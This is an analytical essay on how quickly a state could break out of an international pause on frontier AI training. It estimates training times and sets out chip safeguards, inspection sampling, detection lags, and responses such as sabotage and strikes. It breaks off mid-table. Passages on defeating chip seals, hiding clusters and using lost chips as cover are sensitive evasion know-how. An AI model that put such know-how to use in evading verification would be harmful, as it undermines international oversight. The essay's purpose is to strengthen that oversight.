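An H100 peaks at 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, twice its peak with the 16-bit numbers assumed in the earlier examples. Shorter numbers are less precise, but DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit, so a state could probably do the same. At 40% of peak, each chip does about 7.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and 100,000 of them finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days. The table gives times for other run sizes.

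| Size of run | 10,000 H100s | 20,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 500,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 146 days | 73 days | 15 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 years | 1 year | 73 days | 15 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4 years | 2 years | 146 days | 29 days |
| 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 12 years | 6 years | 14 months | 88 days |

Number format significantly affects breakout time. In the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run, a state that freed 1,000 chips a day and then trained on them needed 108 days, but with 8-bit numbers it would need 76. A legal limit measured in FLOP counts operations in both formats equally, so negotiators who assumed the slower format would overestimate how much time they had.

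Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 405B provides a check on the 40% figure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats its training run, on 16,000 H100s, as typical of frontier development. Meta reported that the run took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 31 million chip-hours, which is 80 days on all 16,000 chips. The run used 16-bit numbers, and the chips averaged about 35% of their peak speed at that precision. At 40%, the formula predicts 70 days, which is close enough for this purpose.

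A state in a breakout might use its chips less efficiently. The chips have to wait for one another at every step, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, so one failed chip or slow link can hold up thousands of others. If technicians have just forced the chips open and damaged some of them, and the manufacturer no longer supplies spare parts, 20% of peak performance may be more realistic. The training run would then take 146 days instead of 73.

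### How large frontier runs are now

Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a rougher estimate for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. He says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training it probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

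Turning that into FLOP requires some guesses. If the chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of peak, 100,000 of them would have done between 0.8 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. If they were Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips, which are about two and a half times as fast, the total would be 2 to 3 × 10^27. The estimate also doesn't specify how many more than 100,000 chips OpenAI used, or whether they all worked on the model the whole time.

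A state with 100,000 H100s would need about four months to repeat the run at the bottom of this range and about 15 months at the top.

### What shortens the run

Better training methods reduce the FLOP needed for a model of a given capability, and Barnett cites estimates that they do so by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After one year, the 73-day run would take 24 days at the low end and about 30 hours at the high end. The high rate can't last long, because two years of it would cut the run to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

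Estimates of this kind typically compare how much computation developers need to match an existing model. A prohibited run would probably aim to surpass the best existing model, so the state would have nothing to copy and its new methods might fail. Progress could therefore be slower than estimated, though it's hard to say by how much.

Newer chips shorten the run in direct proportion to their speed, provided their memory and links keep up. With 100,000 Blackwell chips, the run takes 29 days instead of 73. More computing power helps much less with research. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computation spent on research only doubles the pace at which capability improves, whereas quadrupling the number of chips cuts the time for a fixed run to roughly a quarter. If that is right, a larger stock of chips is most dangerous when the state holding it already knows what it wants to train.

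A state that already has the weights of an existing model (the numbers that make up the model) can also skip the first stage of training. Developers build most current systems in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In the second, they train it further on narrower goals, often through reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same problems many times, and developers score the attempts and adjust the weights towards whatever worked.

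DeepSeek's figures show how much this can save. The company reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 and about 147,000, or 5% as many, for the further training that turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. At that ratio, a state could replace its 73-day run with one of about four days. But 5% is probably too low for a model that goes well beyond the frontier, because leading developers have since put a much larger share of their computation into this further training, and R1 was better than V3 mainly at mathematics, coding and similar problems.

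Reinforcement learning also changes which chips are useful. Most of the computation goes into trial runs, in which the model works on problems, and separate groups of chips can do these without fast connections to one another. Only adjusting the weights requires a tightly linked cluster. A safeguard that limits how many chips an owner can link would therefore slow this kind of training less than the first stage. However, chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak speed when running a model than when training one. A run that relies heavily on trials might take fewer FLOP but more time per FLOP, so a calculation that assumes 40% of peak speed throughout would underestimate how long it takes.

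### How a fixed limit loses its meaning

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the smallest run its parties consider dangerous takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP when they sign. Training methods then become three times as efficient each year, while the number of chips stays the same.

| Years since signing | FLOP for the same dangerous model | Time on 100,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
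|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 73 days | 81,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 24 days | 27,000 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 8 days | 9,000 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | under 3 days | 3,000 |

If a state can free 1,000 chips a day and starts training when it has enough, its breakout time falls from 171 days at the signing to 99 days a year later, even if no one cheats or tampers with a safeguard in the meantime. After about 18 months, the dangerous run falls below the limit, and any party can then lawfully train the model in about two weeks on 100,000 chips with their safeguards intact.

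The last column is probably the more worrying one. To hide its run, a state would need 81,000 chips in the first year of the agreement but only 3,000 three years later, and 3,000 chips would be much easier to leave out of a declaration.

The parties can respond by lowering the limit, but only once they notice the improvement, and a state that discovers a better method has a strong incentive to keep it secret. A forum post from September 2026, *ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause*, suggests rules for when advances become public. If someone leaks a way to make training 20% more efficient, the authority overseeing the pause should consider ordering the destruction of the most capable permitted model, so that everyone has to start from a weaker one. If someone publishes the weights of a model above the permitted level, the authority should cut the number of chips each holder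 may keep. These rules would keep breakout time roughly constant, but governments would have to agree in advance to give up models and chips because of other people's actions.

### What lengthens the run

By the formula, halving the number of chips doubles the training time, so a cap on chips is the most direct way to lengthen a run. If each company could hold at most 20,000 H100s, none could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in less than a year. But a government that seized the chips of ten companies at the cap in its country would have 200,000 and could in theory finish in 37 days. Moving the chips to one place or training across slow links would add time, but probably not enough to bring the total back to a year. A cap meant to lengthen breakout time therefore has to apply to each country's total.

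Some countries are already well below the largest developers. Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI alone.

Controls on weights lengthen the run by limiting which models the state can start from. Suppose a dangerous model takes 3 × 10^27 FLOP to train from scratch, but only 5 × 10^26 if the state starts from the best permitted model. On 100,000 H100s, removing that model raises the training time from 73 days to 14 months. For this reason, the September post treats chips and weights as partly interchangeable. In its example, a pause that allows GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that allows only a weaker model but twice as many chips.

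The post recommends destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models. It concedes that this can set everyone back only as far as the best model whose weights are already public, and it estimates that such models are six to eight months behind the leaders. Unless the parties to an agreement also find a way to deal with public models, destroying the weights would set research back by only months. Hidden copies, which nobody could rule out, would reduce that delay further. Custody, meaning storage under joint guard, is easier to reverse and to accept, but a government that keeps the guarded building on its own territory can take the weights on the first day of a breakout.

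Knowledge of methods also gives a head start. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's advances, and losing access to them lengthens the time it needs to catch up. The 81% comes from the scenario's assumptions, not from measurement, but it suggests that secrecy around leading research could matter as much as secrecy around weights. The draft treaty's limits on AI research would also help limit this head start.

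Replacing general-purpose chips with inference-only chips would change the calculation most. These chips can run finished models, which is called inference, but can't practically train them. They don't have to be incapable of training, only very slow at it. If such a chip trained at 1% of an H100's speed, 100,000 of them would need 20 years to finish a run that takes 100,000 H100s 73 days. If engineers raised that speed to 10%, the run would take two years.

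Some chips now sold for inference would not pass this test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says owners could probably repurpose some of them, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. A few others may already be rigid enough, because they can only run operations in a fixed order. The paper estimates that manufacturers would need one to four years to produce suitable chips, and expects people to try hard to get around the restrictions.

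The most extreme version builds one model into the chip. Taalas, a Toronto startup, sells the HC1, a chip whose circuits permanently contain the weights of a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B. According to *Hardwired*, a newsletter article, the company claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for a single user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. Nobody had independently tested this. According to *AI baked into silicon*, Taalas can fit a different model by changing two of the chip's roughly 100 metal layers, which takes about two months. The HC1 holds 8 billion weights, so at the same density a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips.

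Etched weights can't be retrained, but the HC1 also has ordinary memory for adapters, small sets of extra numbers that adjust how the model behaves. In principle, a state could run reinforcement-learning trials on such chips, calculate the adjustments on a small number of hidden H100s, and load them back as adapters. The state could only modify an approved model this way, which is much less than training a new one. An agreement meant to prevent small improvements to strong models would also need to restrict that memory.

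### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" in the training of frontier models. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and make inference-only chips instead. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available, and people could keep using approved AI models throughout. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by three of the researchers, explains that scientists could also keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed "preserves" for research they had declared in advance.

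The proposal relies on the supply chain to keep anyone from making more of the old chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for their mirrors. Fithian thinks China has come closest to building its own complete supply chain but still needs components from abroad. The economics might also help. Companies have had little reason to buy chips with a built-in model, because the model is soon outdated. Mint reports the proposal's argument that a pause would remove much of this drawback.

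For existing chips, the plan requires governments to find and register nearly all of them, and to check in the meantime that nobody is training on them. Krueger (2026), a co-author of the plan who runs a non-profit that warns of AI risks, says in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that their analysis suggests governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of the stock. The main argument for this figure is that chips are expensive equipment and leave records when companies make them, sell them and write them off for tax. That is reasonable for companies in countries with working tax authorities, but much weaker for a government that hides its own chips, since it also controls the tax records.

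Phasing out the old chips would take about four to eight years if manufacturers need one to four years to produce inference-only chips, and these displace the old ones at the pace that Petrie and Aarne took from Epoch AI for safeguarded chips. Governments could speed this up by buying or destroying old chips, at great cost. Until the old chips are gone, a party's breakout time still depends on how quickly it can escape the checks on them, and Fithian says that the verification tools are still in development. So the hardwired pause would still need safeguards on existing chips, at least in its first years.

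According to the paper, the pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient, but an incomplete count of existing chips could keep countries from sustaining it. In the Nautilus interview, Holliday says "maybe 10 years", assuming that the United States and China both take part and want the pause as long as each can confirm that the other is complying.

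A rough calculation shows how much a decade-long pause depends on training efficiency. Suppose the world has ten million H100-class chips and governments miss 0.1% of them, or 10,000, which all end up with one cheating state. To advance the frontier, that state would have to train a model stronger than Astra, which might take at least 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A run started at the beginning of the pause would take 12 years. If methods improve threefold a year, training an equally capable model would take four years when started one year into the pause, 16 months when started after two years, and about five months after three. For training to still take a year at the end of the decade, methods could improve by only about 28% a year.

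This may be too pessimistic about the pause. Developers find better methods partly by trying them on large clusters, and under a hardwired pause almost nobody would have one. The cheating state would have to take some of its 10,000 chips off training to run experiments. Research would probably slow considerably, but nobody has measured how much progress depends on large experiments, and existing models could still help researchers look for better methods on paper. I would not expect hardware controls to slow progress from threefold to 28% a year unless governments also restricted research.

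## How soon other states would know

Safeguards lengthen a breakout, but other states can use the extra time only once they know about the breakout. In the earlier example of a state that frees 1,000 chips a day for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the safeguards delay the model by 98 days, from day 73 to day 171. But if other states notice nothing until training starts, halfway through the 171 days, they get about 85 days of warning, compared with 73 without safeguards. The safeguards therefore add about 12 days of warning, and the other 86 days of delay pass before other states know they need to act.

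A state that plans to cheat will look for the route that others watch least. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study mostly by RAND researchers, therefore concludes that a monitoring scheme is only about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part is.

### Signals from the chips

A missed licence renewal is probably the quickest signal. The issuer knows on the expiry date which chips have not renewed, so the lag is at most the length of the licence. If licences last a week and the state opens 1,000 chips a day, at least 7,000 chips will be overdue after two weeks. To hide this, the state would have to fake renewal requests, which requires the chips' secret keys, and a good enclosure erases those when opened.

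Governments may not want a rival to issue licences for their chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a compromise in which a small, known set of a state's own chips issues the licences and the other parties monitor all communication with that set. This would let them see every renewal but not block any.

Location checks can run daily or even hourly. In a breakout, they would mainly catch chips being moved to a workshop or a secret site. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) also want chips to log each time they power on or off, and owners to explain any gaps when inspectors visit. Tamper-resistant cameras could cover the time between visits.

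None of this helps much if the state can exploit a software flaw to change what the chips report. The chips could then go on renewing their licences and confirming their location while they train the forbidden model.

### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors can catch large-scale tampering by examining very few chips. Suppose that each chip has a probability p of being in this month's sample. A tampered chip escapes with probability 1 − p, and if the choices are independent, n tampered chips all escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

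1 − (1 − p)^n

If inspectors examine one chip in 10,000 each month and the state has tampered with 20,000, the chance that they examine at least one tampered chip in the first month is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. After two months it is 98%.

Aarne and Petrie use the same formula in a footnote about testing newly made devices. If testers sample one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of sampling at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. The figure is correct, but the footnote mistakenly describes the formula as the chance that testers sample none of the batch, which is (1 − p)^n, or 37%.

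Inspecting one in 10,000 chips each month takes only ten inspections in a fleet of 100,000. Ten are enough because a fifth of the fleet is tampered with, so on average two of the chips inspected will have broken seals. If the state holds a million chips and tampers with 20,000, inspectors need about 100 inspections a month for the same result. The number of inspections matters more than the share of devices they cover. If each seal protects a rack of 72 chips, the 100,000-chip fleet has only about 1,400 seals, but inspectors still need to examine about ten a month.

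To calculate the detection lag from this, we must account for the growing number of opened chips. If inspections are spread evenly over the month, each opened chip has a 1 in 300,000 chance of inspection per day. If the state opens 1,000 chips a day, the expected number found after t days is t²/600, and the chance that inspectors have found at least one is 1 − e^(−t²/600). The table gives the results for a fleet of 100,000 chips.

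| Chips opened per day | 50% chance of a find | 90% chance of a find | Chips opened by the 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64 days | 118 days | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 days | 37 days | 37,000 |
| 10,000 | 6 days | 12 days | all 100,000 |

A small secret team can work longer before inspectors find anything, but it opens far fewer chips in that time. Inspectors would probably catch the team of 100 in the first row before it had opened more than 12,000 chips. A state that can open 10,000 chips a day will probably have opened most of its chips before anyone sees a broken seal.

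These figures assume that inspectors choose the chips themselves, reach them quickly and always recognise tampering. If they recognise it only half the time, the figures for 1,000 chips a day rise to 29 and 53 days. Ten times as many inspections would shorten the lag only by a factor of about three. Inspecting seals would not detect a software attack that leaves them intact.

The state can also turn the inspectors away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, and that nuclear inspectors' practice already allows others to presume the worst when a state refuses. Under a clear rule like this, the lag would end at the first refused visit, at least on paper.

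### Power data and satellite images

From outside, a forbidden training run in a declared data centre looks like any other heavy use. Opening the chips is also hard to notice, because a fleet of 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts and disconnecting 1,000 of them to work on lowers that by 1%.

Meters inside the building would be more useful. Inspectors could compare the power the chips draw with what their declared work should need, and investigate if the chips seem to be doing much more. They could also rerun random segments of a declared training run on trusted chips to check the claimed results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists unsolved problems with both methods and expects the power comparison to have margins of error large enough to conceal a small run. To protect secrets, inspectors might have to read the meters on site, as the IAEA does with its instruments, in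 which case the lag would include the time until their next visit.

Satellites are better at finding data centres than at showing what happens inside them. *How to Catch a GPU* explains that a site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 of the chips fit in a 12-metre container. An automated classifier that the paper cites found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

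Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady 10-megawatt load stands out, but smelters, chip factories, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals have such loads too. The records also come from utilities, and a government carrying out a breakout can tell its utilities what to hand over.

Construction takes months, and satellites might photograph a new site within days of the first digging. Working out what the site is for can take much longer, as happened with Iran's tunnels at Behjatabad.

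### Whistleblowers and spies

A large breakout needs many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 529 named contributors to Meta's Llama 3 models and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Defeating safeguards also takes technicians, hardware security specialists and officials to give the orders. Safeguards that take more work per chip to defeat therefore increase the number of people who could reveal the breakout, unless the state accepts a slower one.

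The sampling formula gives a rough idea of how much the number and loyalty of the people involved matter. If 1,000 technicians each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the breach in any month, the chance of at least one report is 63% a month. If the state instead picks 100 people loyal enough that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report falls to 1% a month. Nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth, and the study calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear.

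People also need a safe way to talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspecting side, and that all visits last equally long so that nobody can tell who reported something. The delay before other states found out would depend partly on how often employees visit. Inspectors might be able to invite most of the leading experts on attacking hardware. One academic the researchers interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. If AI takes over more of the research and engineering, though, a state will need fewer people, and a leak will become less likely.

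Intelligence agencies don't need the state's cooperation, and they can look for preparations as well as the breach itself. Aarne and Petrie expect them to watch for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes, unexplained buildings, factories that could become data centres, and companies that look like fronts. The agencies might learn about a breakout before it begins or only after the model is finished, and no published work gives a basis for estimating the odds. Intelligence is also hard to share, because evidence that would convince a third country may expose the source.

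### Missing chips

Chips fail, get lost and are scrapped, which gives a state an excuse when some disappear. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". A government could move some of its chips to a secret data centre and deny knowing anything about it.

If a state has a million protected chips and 1% of them fail each year, it can expect about 10,000 failures, and chance would usually change that number by only a hundred or so. Another 1,000 losses should stand out within a year, but only if other states know the true failure rate. The state could blame the extra losses on a bad batch. Location checks would show the loss within a day, but other states might need months to show that the explanation was false.

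The state would still have to break the safeguards on the missing chips, but it could do so away from inspectors and cameras. At eight hours per chip, 100 technicians could finish 10,000 chips in 100 days.

The excuse depends on a normal rate of loss, so the best remedy is to lower that rate. Aarne and Petrie suggest that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would leave only missing chips unaccounted for. The parties could also refuse to renew the missing chips' licences, and prove to one another that they had done so. An honest state would lose nothing, since it no longer has the chips, but this would stop a dishonest state from using hidden chips only if the licences were hard to defeat.

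### Undeclared chips without safeguards

Breakout time does not cover undeclared chips without safeguards, which have no licences to renew and no seals to break. The Iranian estimates likewise did not cover a secret plant.

Aarne and Petrie expect a census based on chipmakers' records to find the vast majority of chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of them in large data centres. They concede it would be very hard to prove that no secret government data centre exists.

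*How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the sites of only 15%. The paper estimates that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. If governments could find more than 99.9%, as Krueger claims, at most about 20,000 would be missing. Governments can demand records that Epoch AI cannot, so a serious census would probably leave well below a million unaccounted for, but 20,000 looks optimistic if any large government is trying to hide chips.

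The paper concludes that an agreement must control known chips, track new ones and find hidden ones, and that the last task will fail first as dangerous models come to need less computation. Investigators can find most sites of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody tries to hide them. If a state does try, the paper can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although it considers those near the upper end difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public images, so intelligence agencies may well do better.

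*Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies less on finding buildings. It treats satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements because a careful state could evade them. For hidden chips, it favors tracking each chip from the factory to its destruction, using chips or servers that refuse to run forbidden work, and questioning the people involved. According to the paper, states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks. They could start using the three that depend on people fairly soon, but the three technical layers could probably still be circumvented until much more research is done. This plan is reasonable for chips made after an agreement but much weaker for existing chips, which have already left the factory.

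Both studies are mainly about whether others could find a hidden site, but warning time depends on how soon they would find it. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in 73 days. If other states had a 10% chance of finding it each month, they would have only a 22% chance of doing so before the run ended. A cluster of 10,000 would need two years, so even a 2% monthly chance would add up to 38%. But if training methods improve threefold a year, the smaller cluster could get the same result in 81 days by starting two years later, and at the same 2% monthly chance, the total would fall to about 5%.

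### From evidence to agreement

Convincing other governments may take much longer than finding the first evidence.

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, draws on the talks over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides argued about inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty that the parties signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

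The article argues that the same problem will be harder to solve for AI, because improving one part of verification can make another worse. Inspectors need detailed information to verify a training run, but records of chip use can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. A state will therefore try to limit what inspectors see, which leaves them less certain. Better AI tools help inspectors detect violations, but also help them extract secrets from harmless-looking data. Domestic opponents of the agreement can point to any remaining uncertainty and demand more verification.

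This argument is strong for records of what chips compute but weaker for seals. A broken seal shows that someone opened the device but reveals almost nothing about the owner's research, so a state has less reason to keep inspectors away from seals. Hardware that clearly shows tampering could avoid part of the trade-off.

Even then, one broken seal might be an accident. If other states insist on three, and the suspect state is opening 1,000 chips a day, inspectors need 57 days instead of 37 for a 90% chance of finding enough evidence. The other states would then probably want an explanation and a closer look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists steps for ambiguous cases, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers and partial penalties. Each step lets an honest state clear itself but also gives a dishonest one more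 time. The parties could save some of that time by agreeing in advance what counts as a serious breach, as they would under the agreement imagined in *War on the Rocks*.

Spreading the run over several companies or countries causes a different delay, because other states may know that someone is training a forbidden model but not who is responsible or whether a government is behind it. The RAND study proposes requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations they could be expected to notice, so that a failure to report would count against them.

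For the 171-day breakout, two to four months seems a fair guess for the whole lag if inspections work as described. That includes five to eight weeks to find enough broken seals and a few weeks to two months for investigation and argument. Other states would have roughly 50 to 110 days left. The lag would be longer if governments responded as they did to Iran's breaches, which they debated for years. If a software flaw let the state unlock every chip at once, inspectors would have no broken seals to find, and breakout would take little more than the 73 days of training. Even a two-month lag would then leave less than two weeks.

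## What others could do in the time left

In the 171-day breakout, other governments would have roughly 50 to 110 days left once they agreed on what was happening. They could try to stop the run by persuading the state to give up or by destroying what it needs. They could also let the run finish and offset it, for example by training a similar model themselves. No government has faced an AI breakout, so the times in the table are rough guesses, based on the Iranian case where possible.

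| Response | Time to decide and carry out | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic demands | one to four weeks | stops it only if the state gives in |
| Sanctions | one to three months to adopt, a year or more to hurt | stops it only if the state gives in |
| Cutting off chips and equipment | days to weeks | hardly affects this run, slows later ones |
| Resuming one's own training | days to start if chips only report, months if they enforce rules, plus the training itself | offsets it |
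| Sabotage by cyberattack | days if spies already have access, otherwise months or more | delays it |
| Strikes on known sites | days to weeks | stops it, or delays it if the state has hidden chips |

### Demands, sanctions and cut-offs

A demand for an explanation can go out within hours. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that warns against building superintelligence, gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer does not satisfy the other states, a 15-member council can order an inspection by majority vote, and the accused state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. This takes about a week on paper, but real bodies are slower. Heinonen expected the IAEA's board to need a week or two just to act on an open breach.

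Demands let an innocent state clear itself, but a state that has already opened thousands of chips will have expected them. It will have expected sanctions too, and those take longer. Goldston doubted that new sanctions could change the minds of Iran's leaders within a year, and a government that expects to have its model in under four months has even less reason to yield. The model treaty puts trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council ahead of sabotage or force, except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations. A breakout that takes months would probably qualify as an exception. If governments tried those measures first anyway, they could use up most of their warning time.

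Cutting off the state's supplies is quicker. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think powerful states could cut off the best AI hardware for months or years because its supply chains are so fragile. But the state in a breakout already has its chips. If 1% of them fail each year, as in the earlier example of missing chips, it loses about 0.2% during a 73-day run. At ten times that failure rate, it would lose only about 2%. A blockade matters more afterwards, when the state wants chips to train a successor or to run the new model on a large scale.

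If the chips need operating licences, the issuer can also refuse to renew them. A state that frees 1,000 of its 100,000 chips a day still has 40,000 under licence after 60 days, and those would stop working when their licences ran out. Its technicians could go on freeing them, but the state would lose any ordinary AI services running on those chips long before it had a model.

### Sabotage and strikes

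Force is probably the fastest way to stop a run at a known site. Israel and the United States took 12 days to destroy or badly damage Iran's three enrichment plants, one of them inside a mountain. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the data centres behind frontier AI are so large and give off so much heat that a state can't easily put them underground.

The value of a strike depends a lot on its timing. Suppose strikes destroy every declared chip during the 171-day breakout, but the state has hidden 10,000 H100s elsewhere. If the strikes come on day 80, just before training starts, the hidden chips would need two years for the whole run. If they come on day 150, training is three-quarters done, and the hidden chips could finish it in about six months, as long as the state has saved a copy of the unfinished model.

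Once the training run is over, strikes achieve much less, because the state may have hidden copies of the model. Barnett thinks others would then need to at least monitor what the developer runs on its chips. A government that has just broken out of one monitoring scheme is unlikely to accept a stricter one.

Cyberattacks are less likely than missiles to start a war, but they probably achieve less. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice if someone corrupted the model, and they could go back to the last good saved copy. If a state saves its model every day and takes a week to notice the damage, an attack sets it back little more than a week. Malware can also destroy hardware, as Stuxnet did in Iran, but MIRI estimates that Stuxnet hit only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected.

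Attackers would therefore have to sabotage the run again and again. Barnett and Scher list the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question, and warn that governments may be too slow to develop the methods. The table's figure of a few days applies only if an intelligence agency has already gained access to the data centre.

### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Governments might prevent the breakout altogether by threatening sabotage in advance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before the rival could build an AI system capable of dominating it, and that since both sides know this, neither should try to build one. The possible attacks escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres,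 and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The paper denies advocating attacks and describes MAIM as a situation that may soon exist between major powers.

Most critics start with the red line for sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, a missile launch, while a state can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research as one red line. MIRI replies that a state would cross this line so late that rivals might have almost no time to act. It also finds the proposal circular, because states would have to threaten sabotage to win the right to inspect, but could not tell when to carry out the threat without inspections.

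In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold worries that American agencies might see China buying chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence. They might also miss a real attempt that relied on a new training method. Two governments could also each decide to strike first for fear that the other will.

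An agreement with hardware safeguards would address much of this problem. The parties could define the red line as a fleet of opened chips, a refused inspection or an undeclared cluster, and inspectors could recognise any of these while the violating state was still months from having a dangerous model. MIRI itself recommends earlier red lines of this kind, based on chip production or large concentrations of chips.

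Safeguards do less to resolve doubts about sabotage itself. Wildeford and Delaney write that a state can rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere, and that it can deter sabotage with threats of its own. They cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. MIRI reports that sabotage slowed both sides but halted neither in the war games it has seen, though it acknowledges that the sample is small. If sabotage can only delay a project, the threat must include wider punishment to deter the project, which makes escalation more likely.

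Three RAND analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), make a different objection. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, their *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* argues that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having it attacked, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. This is a good objection to MAIM without an agreement. Under an agreement, a party that stays within the limits keeps its chips and the services that run on them, both of which it could lose in an attack.

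Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that the threat is useful even against a rival who can't be deterred. The rival would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would make its intentions clearer. They add that deterrence can work without an exact red line. American generals have said that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has yet tested that limit by taking down the US power grid with a cyberattack.

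These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on leaders being willing to attack a nuclear-armed rival. Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States attacked it. Barnett thinks leaders might be unwilling to commit to such attacks, though he expects those who are worried enough to restrain their own AI to follow through. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing, but warns that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if AI projects grew so resistant to sabotage that only missile strikes could stop them.

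Other RAND work proposes ways to rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict through resilience, including that of the AI industry. If a rival's new model could do less damage, governments could wait longer to respond. But a country whose AI industry can survive an attack is also harder to stop if it breaks out.

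### Restarting one's own training

Many governments would probably resume their own training first, because that carries much less risk of war than an attack. How quickly this works depends on what the chips do. Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements that rely on verification, in which chips only report on their work, from agreements in which the chips enforce rules.

If the chips only report, nothing in the hardware prevents a forbidden run. Each party holds back because it expects the others to do the same, and if one cheats, the rest can redirect their chips at once. If the chips enforce the rules, a party can't suddenly leave, because changing the rules takes signatures from all or most of the parties. But if one party finds a way around the rules, the others are still bound by them and have to free their own chips before they can begin to catch up.

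The table compares a cheat with a rival. Both have 100,000 H100s and want to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Where technicians must defeat the safeguards by hand, each side frees 1,000 chips a day. In the first row, the rival notices missing reports within a week and takes two more weeks to decide.

| Chips and method of cheating | Cheat finishes | Rival responds | Rival finishes | Cheat's lead |
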